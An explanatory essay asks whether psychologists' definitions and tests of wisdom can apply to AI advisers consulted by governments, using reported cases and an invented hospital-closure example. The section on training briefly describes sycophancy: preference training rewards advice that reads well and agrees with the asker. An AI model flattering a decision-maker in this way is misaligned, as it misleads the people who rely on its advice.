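# Can wisdom in AI advisers be defined and measured?

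## What is an AI adviser, and why ask whether it is wise?

An AI adviser is a language model that a person consults while still making the decision themselves. A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. People who govern now ask these programs questions, many of which have no known correct answer, such as whether to close a hospital or how a foreign public will react to the capture of its president. We call human advisers wise when they are good at such questions, and psychologists have spent about four decades trying to define wisdom and test for it. It is unclear whether their definitions and tests apply to a machine.

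### How a language model comes to give advice

A language model works by predicting text. It computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first set the model's billions of internal numbers by running it over a vast body of writing and correcting the numbers whenever its prediction is off. The resulting program can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet helpful. It may follow a question with another question, for example, because that is the most likely continuation on an exam paper.

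Human ratings supply much of the rest. Raters mark which of two answers to the same request they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard version, if two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. They also use other kinds of training, such as ratings by other AI models and problems in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the result. But advice about closing a hospital can't be checked right away, so training for that sort of advice has to rely largely on somebody's preference or a program's imitation of it.

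Raters choose between answers when they read them, without seeing the results of following the advice, such as how a hospital closure turned out after five years. Training on their choices therefore rewards advice that looks good on reading. Readers also tend to like agreement, which is one source of what researchers call sycophancy.

### Advising and deciding

An AI adviser gives its output to a person who can ignore it and who has to answer for what happens next. By contrast, a government program that refuses a benefit claim whenever income passes a threshold settles the matter unless the claimant appeals. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had guidance for British civil servants rewritten in the autumn of 2026 because it discouraged them from using AI. The new version still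 made staff responsible for any content or decisions they produced with AI. A draft of the Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably* also requires officials to use their own judgement, be ready to explain any decision they made with AI, and tell people that they used it.

Advice is harder to separate from decisions and from information in practice than on paper. An official who signs whatever the model produces has kept the decision in name only. A model that condenses four hundred consultation responses into one page has given a kind of advice, even if nobody asked for a recommendation, because the reader will never see what the page leaves out.

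### Who asks, and for what

The 2026 case with the highest stakes rests on thin evidence. TIME magazine reported on 1 October that President Donald Trump had spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, while Musk was there for a meeting. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the magazine's account, in which Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. The account of this exchange comes from one official who was present. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026.

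On 28 October two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to ask Trump whether he had really been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They told him to preserve all such exchanges that he or his staff had had with any chatbot. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) notes that they also wanted a briefing by 11 November. Much of their complaint concerns the quality of the adviser. They object that Trump consulted a chatbot instead of Congress, that chatbots make mistakes, that designers can tilt the answers to suit themselves, and that this chatbot's owner has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies.

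The letter comes from political opponents of the president and reads that way. The AFP news agency was more careful, reporting in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. The public has a report that the president asked a chatbot a question and got an answer, but how much that answer influenced him is unknown.

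The British case is smaller and somewhat better documented. In November the Mail on Sunday published photographs of an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a train, the day before Burnham spoke to the Welsh Labour conference. *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the aide had asked how to make the speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street replied that the prime minister writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft. The suggestions reportedly stayed out of the final text (AFP, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work*, New Vision, 2026). If that is right, ChatGPT gave advice in the ordinary sense, since somebody asked for comments, read them and didn't use them.

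Most use is duller than either story. Researchers at the European Commission interviewed 31 people about generative AI in public administration, and in the European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) they describe civil servants drafting emails, summarising reports and sometimes flagging compliance problems. Estimates of how many public servants do this sort of thing vary a good deal:

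| Source | Whom they asked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) | 3,335 public servants in ten countries | Over 70% use AI; 18% think governments use it effectively |
| Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* | Public-sector employees, for the polling firm Gallup, late 2025 | 43% use AI at least a few times a year; 21% daily or several times a week |
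| Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025* | 343,961 British civil servants, autumn 2025 | 27% say AI saves them an hour or more a week |

Google sponsored the survey with the highest figure, and Gallup's 43% includes people who open a chatbot only a few times a year, so neither number is strong evidence alone. The upward trend is clearer, since Gallup's figure was 17% in the spring of 2023.

The British survey is the most useful of them because it is large and breaks down the answers by employer. 57% of respondents at the department for science and technology reported saving an hour a week, as did at least half at the Treasury, but only 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* attributes the spread partly to access and skills and partly to the work itself, since AI can help more easily with policy and analysis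 than with running a large operation. If so, the benefit is greatest close to where officials prepare policy. However, only 59% of those invited took part, they estimated their own savings, and time saved does not measure the quality of the advice.

Some governments forbid the use of AI for particular tasks. Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but their departments do not allow them to generate answers to members of parliament or the press with AI, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026).

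### An invented case: the rural hospital

None of these episodes comes with enough detail to examine the advice itself, so the following case is invented. Later sections return to it.

A health minister is deciding whether to close a small rural hospital. It has 40 beds, and the next hospital, which is larger, is a 50-minute drive away. The small hospital's surgeons perform so few operations of each kind that they struggle to keep up their skills, and the ministry cannot fill the hospital's nursing posts. The town opposes closure. The minister describes all this to a language model, adds that the savings would go to ambulances and the larger hospital, and writes, "I am inclined to close it. Is that the right decision?"

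The minister's question shows a leaning towards closure. A model could reply with a well-organised case for it. Or it could ask what that road is like in January, who in the town has no car, and whether the ministry has tried sharing surgeons between the two sites. The minister might well prefer the first reply, but that doesn't settle which reply is better advice.

### Why accuracy tests do not settle it

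The usual way to test a language model is to give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This is the right test for part of an adviser's job. Raskin and Garcia cite a CNN report about an intelligence document which alleged that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the document's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. (Nobody has shown that Grok was involved.) Good judgement elsewhere would not have made up for that factual error. In the hospital case, too, an adviser would be no use to a minister if it got the travel time, the budget or the surgical ward's record wrong.

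Even if the model gets every one of them right, the minister still has to weigh safer surgery for some patients, a longer journey for a woman in labour, and jobs in the town against one another. Measurement can't determine how many extra minutes on the road are worth one fewer surgical complication. Two people can accept the same figures and still disagree about closure because they care about different things, so an answer key for this question would reflect the values of whoever wrote it.

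Another difficulty is that nobody knows how likely the nurses are to move to the larger hospital rather than leave the profession, or how likely the ambulance service is to fill its new posts. One can check a weather forecaster by collecting all the days given a 70% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. But a country closes few hospitals, each in its own circumstances, so there are not enough similar cases to count.

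Waiting to see how things turn out helps less than one might expect. Suppose 60 people a year in the district die of emergencies, and closing the hospital would raise that to 63. Chance alone moves a yearly count of 60 up or down by about eight. An analyst would need more than fifty years of records from before the closure, and as many from after it, to distinguish three extra deaths a year from chance by the usual statistical standard. Even then, the records wouldn't show how many people would have died in the later years if the hospital had stayed open.

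The Venezuelan story shows that, in the meantime, people judge an adviser by a result they happen to notice. Celebrations followed Maduro's capture, and Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious, according to officials who spoke to TIME. But this was one forecast, and not a hard one, since the fall of an unpopular ruler usually pleases many people. The celebrations may not even have confirmed it, because Raskin and Garcia describe the people who celebrated as exiles living in the United States, who are not a fair sample of Venezuelans. The forecast also covered only a small part of the decision. It did not address whether the operation was lawful, who would govern afterwards or how the neighbouring countries would respond. A good human adviser might have raised these questions without being asked, but the published accounts do not record whether Grok did.

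The alternative is to judge the adviser's reasoning at the time it gives the advice. This means asking whether the adviser admitted what it could not know, considered who would be worse off and how things might change, and looked for a balance between the interests at stake. Psychologists call this kind of thinking wise reasoning and have built tests for it.

### Three terms from measurement

Nobody can see wisdom directly, so researchers testing for it must infer it from behaviour. They call such a quality a construct. Physical fitness is an everyday example. No instrument measures it directly, so a doctor infers it from the patient's resting pulse, time over a mile and condition after climbing two flights of stairs. The conclusion depends on how the doctor defines fitness, and a weightlifter and a marathon runner may define it differently.

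Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result across raters, items or occasions. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos, then 74, then 67 within one minute is unreliable, and there is no point in asking which reading is true. This problem is acute with language models. The Government Digital Service warns officials that they may get a different response if they ask the same question again. If the model favours closing the hospital on Monday and advises delay on Tuesday, a score based on Monday's answer may measure little beyond that answer. A tester would have to ask many times, in several wordings, and have more than one person mark the replies.

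Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. Suppose someone judges restaurants by the length of the queue outside. Two people counting the same queue will agree, so the measure is highly reliable. But the queue may be long because the food is cheap, the kitchen is slow, or the place is famous from television. To trust queue length as a measure of cooking, we would need evidence that longer queues go with better meals when price and fame are equal. A wisdom score for an AI adviser needs the same sort of support. If markers give high marks to a reply that mentions the townspeople, concedes some uncertainty and ends on a balanced note, the adviser may reason well about the hospital, or it may only write like people who do.

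## What do psychologists mean by wisdom?

Psychologists have not settled on one definition of wisdom, but they mostly agree that wise people admit what they don't know, look at a problem from several sides and expect circumstances to change. They disagree about whether wisdom also requires good character, concern for the common good or some hard experience of life. A person could have all of these, but it is much less clear that a language model could.

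### Expert knowledge about life

The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin started the first large research programme on wisdom in the 1980s. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define it as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. They gave people short problems about invented characters and asked them to think aloud. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained judges scored the answers on five criteria, which in the girl's case might work like this:

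- **Factual knowledge about life.** The answer shows an understanding of how attachments at 15 tend to develop and what early marriage does to a girl's schooling.
- **Procedural knowledge about life.** It includes ways of handling the situation, such as how to talk to her without driving her away.
- **Lifespan contextualism.** It considers her age, family, culture and circumstances. She may be seriously ill, or live where people often marry young.
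- **Value relativism.** It recognises that her family may rank marriage above education, without treating all values as equally good.
- **Recognition and management of uncertainty.** Nobody knows how she will feel in five years, so the advice leaves her a way back.

Experts in any subject, such as physics or chess, need factual and procedural knowledge, but Baltes and Staudinger regard the other three criteria as specific to wisdom. They call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five, so a well-informed but overconfident answer fails, as does a modest and tolerant answer that shows no knowledge.

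### Balance, compassion and hard experience

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg focuses more on the solution than on the thinking behind it. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, explain that a wise solution in Sternberg's balance theory serves the common good by balancing a person's own interests against those of other people and the wider community, over the short and long term. It also balances three possible responses to a situation: adapting to it, changing it or leaving it. The health minister could adapt by running the hospital as a small clinic, try to change the situation by paying nurses more, or leave it by closing the hospital. Sternberg thinks people find such solutions with tacit knowledge, meaning know-how they picked up without being taught and often can't put into words.

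The sociologist Monika Ardelt defines wisdom as a combination of three personality traits. The cognitive dimension is a desire to know the truth, especially about oneself and one's relations with others. The reflective dimension is a willingness to look at events from many perspectives, which helps people see past their own biases. The compassionate dimension is sympathetic love for others.

Judith Glück and Susan Bluck ask how people become wise. Many people go through illness, divorce or the birth of a child, but only some seem to grow wiser from it. In their MORE Life Experience Model, Glück and Bluck attribute the difference to four resources. The first is mastery, which means accepting that you can't control much of life while trusting that you will cope. The second is openness to new views and experiences. The third is reflectivity, the habit of thinking hard about what happened and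 questioning your own part in it. The fourth is sensitivity to emotions and the ability to regulate them.

### Wise reasoning

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, studies the narrower concept of wise reasoning. Oakes, Brienza and colleagues list four aspects of it in *Wise reasoning*: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering perspectives broader than the issue at hand, being alert to possible change, and looking for a compromise or a way to integrate different opinions.

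Oakes and colleagues take their example from a letter to an advice columnist. A woman's husband insists on showing political news clips to their guests, who are too polite to object, and refuses to stop. Oakes and colleagues suggest that she could first recognise that she doesn't fully know why he does it and that he may not always behave this way. She could then consider how the guests see it and whether some arrangement would suit both them and her husband. These steps don't tell her what to do, and two people could reason equally wisely about the letter and reach different conclusions. This makes the approach useful for assessing advice on questions that have no known correct answer.

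### Attempts to combine the definitions

In 2020 Grossmann and nine colleagues, including Ardelt, published a common model based on a survey of wisdom researchers. Its first part is perspectival metacognition. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has forgotten a name or should recheck a sum. It is perspectival when one seeks, weighs and combines several viewpoints on a problem, which may have no correct answer to check against. The second part is moral and consists of balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing the truth, and feeling a common humanity with other people.

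In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), Glück complained that the group had barely described the existing models, and that their own model was quite similar to Sternberg's. Her point about credit is fair, but if a survey of experts leads to something like an older theory, that is mildly encouraging for the theory.

In their own synthesis, Glück and Weststrate try to explain why people who reason well in a laboratory may behave foolishly at home. They divide wisdom into cognitive components (knowledge of life and oneself, metacognition and self-reflection) and noncognitive ones (curiosity and open-mindedness, concern for others, and emotion regulation). The noncognitive components determine how far a person can draw on the cognitive ones under stress. A father may know a great deal about teenagers and still be too angry to use that knowledge when his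 daughter comes home at three in the morning.

Glück and Weststrate also argue that behaviour can be wise even if it turns out badly, because some situations have no good solution. Most people telling stories of their own wisdom, though, seem to assume that wise behaviour turns out well. Glück and Weststrate write that, as of 2022, no study had tested whether knowledge of life is related to wisdom, because everybody had assumed it was. They chose the components of their model partly by thought experiment, so the model is better seen as a reasonable proposal than as an established theory.

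### How wise thinking is supposed to work

*Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, applies this research to AI. Its authors include Grossmann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. It is an opinion article with no new experiments, but it gives the most detailed account of what wise thinking consists of.

They start with the intractable problems that people need wisdom for, which calculation cannot solve. Sometimes the difficulty is in the goals. Two values may have no common scale, or a choice may change what the person wants, as having a child often does. In other cases nobody can assign probabilities, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, tiny differences at the start have large effects, the situation keeps changing, or it is unlike anything seen before. Other problems would take an impossible amount of computation to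 solve. The hospital case involves at least two of these difficulties, since its values have no common scale and its outcomes have no reliable probabilities.

People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce candidate solutions. Some are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a minister might use in never closing a service until its replacement is running. Another strategy is to build a story of causes and analogies, for example from a closure in a neighbouring region. A third is formal analysis, such as an estimate of deaths and costs under each option. But the rule of thumb may support delay while the cost estimate supports closing at once.

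Metacognition therefore has three jobs. It has to seek the inputs that the strategies need, resolve conflicts between strategies, and monitor outcomes, which means checking whether a proposed solution is plausible before acting on it. Johnson and colleagues name six strategies that help:

| Strategy | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Being aware of what one does and doesn't know | Admitting that the number of nurses who would transfer is unknown |
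| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways events could unfold | Planning for ambulance posts that stay empty |
| Context adaptability | Seeing how this situation resembles or differs from others | Asking whether a successful closure elsewhere involved such a long drive |
| Epistemic deference | Being willing to defer to others' expertise | Accepting the surgeons' account of how much practice they need |
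| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several people's viewpoints | Finding out how residents without cars would travel |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and integrating conflicting interests | Looking for a plan that both the town and the wider district can accept |

The strategies often work in sequence. In one of the article's examples, a leading cardiologist realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether the case is too unusual for his expertise to apply, and then adopts his view.

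On this account, wisdom requires more than modest language. An adviser that writes "we cannot know how many nurses would move" has shown some humility. If it then suggests that the ministry ask the nurses before deciding, its humility has also affected its advice.

### Thinking or character?

Ardelt objects to treating wisdom as a body of expert knowledge. She thinks a truth that someone understands only intellectually remains theory, and becomes wisdom when the person has realised it through experience and changed as a result. For example, someone can explain that everybody makes mistakes and still hold a grudge against a colleague for ten years. She also believes that Baltes and Grossmann wrongly left emotional skills out of their definitions, according to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?* (2026).

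Baltes and Staudinger see wisdom as a product of whole cultures and call individuals only "weak" carriers of it. They would look for it in constitutions and religious writings as well as in people. In one of their group's experiments, some participants discussed a life problem with a person close to them, or imagined doing so, and then had time to reflect before answering. Their scores rose by nearly one standard deviation, which would put an average participant above roughly four in five of the others. Such a large gain from ten minutes of considering someone else's thoughts makes it hard to argue that wisdom lies wholly in one person's character.

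Wise reasoning also varies a good deal within the same person. Glück and Weststrate cite experiments in which people reasoned more wisely about a problem when they imagined it happening to somebody else, and Americans reasoned more wisely about US politics when they took an Icelander's point of view. Oakes and colleagues take such variation as evidence that wisdom isn't a fixed trait. Glück and Weststrate argue instead that the variation must come from people's feelings and motives, since people don't lose their knowledge of life from one day to the next. They conclude that a definition of wisdom that covers only reasoning can't explain the variation.

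This last argument is strong for people dealing with their own troubles but weaker for advisers, since a minister can get excellent advice from an unpleasant person. But an adviser's character does matter when the adviser has a reason not to be candid. A courtier may keep quiet for fear of losing a post, and training that rewards agreement could have much the same effect on a language model, whether or not it feels anything.

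### Is the common good part of it?

Sternberg holds that wisdom differs from practical intelligence because it aims at the common good. Most people would call an adviser cunning rather than wise if it studied the townspeople's views closely, admitted what it could not predict and considered several scenarios, all to find the week when announcing the closure would cause the least protest.

Few researchers outright reject concern for others as part of wisdom. Baltes and Staudinger assumed that all five of their criteria involved it, and later considered making it explicit because readers might think they had ignored it. Glück and Weststrate report a survey in which wisdom experts rated possible components of wisdom from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge averaged 8.8 and altruism between 7 and 8, so the experts saw altruism as important but less central.

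The main reason for leaving moral aims out is that people disagree about what is good. Johnson and colleagues would rather give AI systems the right strategies than the "right" values, partly because building in today's values could stall moral progress. They acknowledge that most models of wisdom include the common good, but suggest that self-interest may often promote it anyway, because people who deal with each other repeatedly or have a reputation to protect benefit from looking after others. A minister about to leave office may have less of this incentive to look after a small town. Omitting the common good looks like a mistake in a definition meant for advisers to governments, although including it requires the tester to specify whose good counts and for how much.

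### Does wisdom need lived experience?

Ardelt holds that only personal experience leads to wisdom, while the Berlin group did not consider it necessary. The MORE model falls between these views, holding that experience matters but that people who are eager to grow can also learn from what happened to others. Glück is now testing a version of this idea in a study of several years, according to Knowable Magazine. Her participants will play story-driven video games full of moral decisions so that she can see whether invented experiences can make people wiser.

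The evidence so far mainly shows that experience alone does not make people wise. Across four Berlin studies with 533 people, wisdom scores did not rise with age between about 25 and 75, though other measures of wisdom give different results. None of this shows that someone could become wise without any experience, because researchers have had no such person to study.

### What people recognise as wisdom

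Glück and Weststrate think a good definition should fit what ordinary people mean by the word, but people in different places may mean different things by it. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 groups, from Canadian students to Meitei speakers in India. Its breakdown by region lists 2,707 participants, though its methods description gives 2,650.

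Participants imagined up to ten people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The people included a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old and the participant. Each participant compared one of these people with the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, and then rated how wise each person was.

The researchers sorted the groups into eight cultural regions, and in each one the answers fell along the same two dimensions. Reflective orientation covers logic, thinking before acting, emotional control and the use of past experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives, and humility. Wisdom ratings correlated more strongly with reflective orientation (0.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (0.23). Participants gave the highest ratings to people they saw as strong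 on both. But when two people seemed equally reflective, and not exceptionally so, participants tended to rate the more caring one as less wise. For example, they saw the scientist and the teacher as similarly reflective and the teacher as warmer, but rated the scientist wiser. This pattern was statistically clear in five of the regions.

So Ardelt is right that compassion belongs to the everyday idea of wisdom, but people seem to give credit for it only once they believe that someone thinks well. But the researchers used convenience samples, many of them students, and a fixed list of characteristics may have made cultures look more alike than they are. The study also measured impressions, and participants consistently saw people of higher social status as more reflective. Participants judged people rather than machines, but if readers judge text the same way, a calm and logical tone, which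 language models can easily produce, will make a chatbot seem much wiser.

### Which definitions could a language model meet?

A language model could in principle meet the definitions of wise reasoning and perspectival metacognition, since neither requires a body or a life history. However, both definitions describe a process, and a reader sees only the model's text. Johnson and colleagues warn that a system could often copy a wise human's decisions without being metacognitively wise itself, and that models' explanations of their answers may not match how they reached them.

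The Berlin criteria are easier to apply to an AI adviser because judges score the answer. Baltes and Staudinger were also willing to find wisdom in documents, so they would have little reason to exclude a language model for not being a person. Sternberg's theory is similarly easy to apply if it requires only that the proposed solution serve the common good. If the adviser must also care about the common good, it is much less clear whether the theory can be applied. The moral half of the 2020 model raises the same difficulty.

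Ardelt's definition excludes language models unless they can feel compassion and learn truths by living through them, and nobody has shown that they can. The MORE model also excludes them, since it describes how people grow through events in their own lives, and a language model has at most read about events in other people's. Glück and Weststrate's model requires emotion regulation, which a system without emotions lacks because it has nothing to regulate. But the purpose of regulation is to stop emotions from getting in the way of knowledge, so such a system might not need it.

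Wise reasoning is therefore a sensible place to start when testing an AI adviser. But it is one of the narrowest definitions of wisdom, so a model that met it would still lack much of what people usually mean by the word.

### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose the language model replies to the health minister: "Nobody can be certain which choice is right, and I don't know how many nurses would move. Patients, surgeons and townspeople will see this differently, and staffing may improve in time. A fair compromise would be to end surgery there, keep the other beds open and review the decision in two years."

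As wise reasoning, this does well. It admits ignorance, mentions other perspectives, allows for change and proposes a compromise, all in three sentences.

A judge using the Berlin criteria would rate the reply lower, because it recognises uncertainty and differences in values but contains almost no knowledge. It leaves out what losing a hospital means to elderly people who expected to die near their families, how to break such news to a town, and what to do if more nurses leave during the two years. The judge would not call the reply wise, since a wise answer must score high on all five criteria.

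Judges using Sternberg's definition would look at the compromise itself. Keeping the remaining beds open takes nurses the ministry can't find and money that would have gone to ambulances. Two judges could agree on every fact in the case and on what the reply says, but still disagree about the compromise. One who thinks the town has a strong claim to care close to home may find the balance about right. Another, who worries more about emergencies across the whole district, may conclude that the plan favours the people most likely to protest.

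## How well do tests of wisdom work on people?

Psychologists can score wisdom fairly consistently, but people who score high on one test often don't on another, and there is little evidence that high scorers make better decisions. In most tests, raters judge what people say about a difficult problem, or people describe either their general character or how they thought during one real event.

### Giving and scoring the tests

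Baltes's group call their think-aloud test the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm. In one problem, people look back on their lives and realise they never achieved what they once wanted. The participant says what a person could consider and do in that situation. Researchers transcribe the answer, and ten trained raters, two for each of the five criteria, mark it from 1 to 7 according to how closely it matches an ideal answer.

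This takes a lot of time and money. Glück, König and colleagues (2013) write in *How to measure wisdom* that they had tried written answers and smaller panels of raters in earlier studies, and that neither worked well. But the test is hard to fake, because participants don't know the criteria or that the researchers are testing for wisdom. In one earlier experiment, asking people to answer wisely made some of them do worse.

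Self-report scales are much cheaper. People mark how far they agree with each statement in a list. Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 statements, such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". Agreeing with many of them lowers the score, as with "You can classify almost all people as either honest or crooked." The psychologist Jeffrey Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40 statements on hard experiences, emotional regulation, reminiscence, openness and humour. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory covers inner peace and feeling part of something larger than oneself.

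Self-report scales have a problem because a foolish person may claim wisdom more readily than a wise one. When Glück's team gave the same people self-report scales and the Berlin test, most participants placed themselves in the upper half of the scales, but raters put most of their Berlin answers in the lower half.

In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce self-flattery while keeping the ease of self-report. Participants taking their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale recall one recent conflict, usually with a friend or colleague. To bring the memory back, they first answer questions about where they were and what they thought and felt. They then rate 21 statements from 1 to 5 by how well each describes what they did at the time, such as "Put myself in the other person's shoes" and "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect".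 The statements cover the four aspects of wise reasoning and how the conflict would look to an outsider. Participants still rate themselves, but on what they did in one conflict rather than on what they are like in general.

### Do raters and tests agree?

The 2013 study by Glück and colleagues is a good check on the older tests because the same people took four of them. The researchers used newspapers and radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia to ask for the names of particularly wise people, and did not accept self-nominations. Of the 82 people nominated, 47 took part, along with 123 controls from the general population. To save money, the researchers transcribed and rated the Berlin answers of only 47 of the controls, matched to the nominees by age and sex.

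Agreement between raters, measured as a correlation (0 when two sets of scores are unrelated, 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly), was 0.72 for procedural knowledge, 0.68 for factual knowledge, 0.61 for value relativism, 0.53 for uncertainty and 0.47 for lifespan contextualism. The raters agreed more about the two kinds of knowledge that any expert needs than about the three criteria that Baltes and Staudinger consider specific to wisdom. These raters were students, and earlier studies got better agreement, possibly because they used middle-aged academics. Adding up ten ratings evens out much of the disagreement. The total score had an internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 would mean that all ten ratings ranked people identically.

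Psychologists say that tests have convergent validity when different measures of the same quality agree. These were the correlations between the four tests:

| | Berlin test | Ardelt's scale | Webster's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardelt's scale | 0.25 | | |
| Webster's scale | 0.23 | 0.26 | |
| Self-Transcendence Inventory | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.25 is low. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 58% of the people in the top half on the Berlin test would also be in the top half on Ardelt's scale, compared with 50% by chance. The difference between talking and ticking boxes can't fully explain the low correlation, because Ardelt's and Webster's scales are both questionnaires and correlate just as weakly with each other.

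Glück's team also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores, called factors, that rise and fall together. It found three, which largely matched the Berlin test, Ardelt's scale and Webster's scale. The Self-Transcendence Inventory was spread across all three. The correlations between the factors were only 0.11 to 0.17. If all the tests measured a single quality called wisdom, these correlations should have been much higher.

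### Could noise explain the disagreement?

Random noise in two tests makes them agree poorly even if both measure the same quality. Statisticians can estimate how well two measures would agree without such noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Ardelt's scale had a reliability of 0.86 and the Berlin test 0.85, which gives:

0.25 / √(0.86 × 0.85) ≈ 0.29

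The correction hardly changes the correlation, but it is probably too small. The 0.85 comes from ten ratings of one answer to one problem, so it reflects disagreement among the raters but not how much a person's performance varies between problems or from day to day. Still, if the true correlation were 0.7 and noise had reduced it to 0.25, the Berlin test's reliability would have to be about 0.15, which would make the test nearly worthless. The 0.25 is also imprecise because it comes from fewer than 100 people. The true figure could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.43, but even 0.43 is low for two tests of the same thing.

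Both tests could still be good measures of different qualities, because Ardelt and the Berlin group define wisdom differently. But a finding about "wise people" from one test may not hold for people who do well on another, and we can't tell from the correlations which test is closer to what we mean by wisdom.

In the same study, Ardelt's scale correlated at 0.59 with openness to experience, an ordinary personality trait, and at 0.63 with people's ratings of how well they handle their own emotions. Both figures are higher than its correlation with any of the other wisdom tests. Ardelt counts emotional skill as part of wisdom and would expect some overlap, but with correlations this high, the scale might largely be measuring an open and even temperament.

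### Do the tests pick out people known for wisdom?

The nominees scored higher than the controls on all four tests, but not by much. On the Berlin test, they averaged 3.17 out of 7, compared with 2.62 for the controls. If scores follow a bell curve, a random nominee would beat a random control about 65% of the time. The nominees were also better educated and had larger vocabularies. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the gap on the Berlin test was just short of statistical significance, while the gaps on the questionnaires remained significant. Across the four tests, being a nominee accounted for only 6% to 14% of the variation in scores.

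The problem may lie in the standard rather than the tests. Some nominators hardly knew their nominees, and people may nominate someone who is merely calm and well spoken. The controls may also have been wiser than average, since only about a tenth of those invited agreed to talk for hours about the hardest events of their lives. But Glück and colleagues had the impression from the interviews that few people in either group were impressively wise. If so, the study provides little evidence of how well the tests work at the top of the range, where they would be most useful.

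### Is it better to ask about one event?

Brienza's team tested their scale on 4,463 people, most of them recruited online, and compared it with the same three general questionnaires. To detect self-flattery, they used statements that almost nobody can honestly endorse, such as "I never regret my decisions". People who scored high on the general wisdom scales tended to endorse more of these statements, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.40. The correlations for the new scale were close to zero. When the researchers rewrote some of its statements to describe general habits, scores correlated with both forms of self-flattery, self-deception (0.17) and managing impressions (0.30). This is good evidence that asking about one event rather than general habits reduces self-flattery.

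The evidence that high scorers are less biased is weaker. The researchers told participants about the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame others for failure, and asked how prone they and the average American were to it. Most people think they are less prone than others. High scorers on the general scales were somewhat more likely to think so, while high and low scorers on the new scale did not differ. Brienza and colleagues count this in the new scale's favour, and it is a better result than the general scales produced. But a test of intellectual humility should identify people who are less prone to this error, so a correlation of zero is a little disappointing. In another task, participants explained the behaviour of people in four short stories. High scorers were slightly less likely to attribute it to character alone or circumstances alone, but the correlation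 (−0.11) accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

In one part of the study, conducted in March 2014 just after the Crimean referendum, 240 people read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine, wrote about what might happen and what should be done, and rated their own reasoning on the 21 statements. Two trained raters then scored about 200 of the texts for wise reasoning, and their scores correlated with the self-ratings at only about 0.19. Brienza and colleagues point out that self-ratings and observers' ratings of other personal qualities agree about as well. Still, people's ratings of how wisely they reasoned about a political question are a poor guide to how wise others judge their answers to be.

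The researchers' main claim is that wise reasoning goes with balancing interests. They asked people how important it had been to influence the other person (a) and to adjust to them (b), each from 0 to 5, and calculated balance as:

(a + b) / 2 − |a − b|

Someone who answers 5 and 1 gets −1, and someone who answers 3 and 3 gets 3. When 300 people described two conflicts each, this balance correlated with wise reasoning at 0.19 for one conflict and 0.33 for the other, while a general wisdom questionnaire showed no link with balance. The result fits Sternberg's theory, but the two measures overlap. Five of the 21 statements are about finding a compromise or resolving the conflict, so people who looked for a compromise would score higher on both. A habit of ticking high numbers would also raise both scores, because answering 5 and 5 gives a balance of 5 while answering 1 and 1 gives 1.

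### How stable is a person's score?

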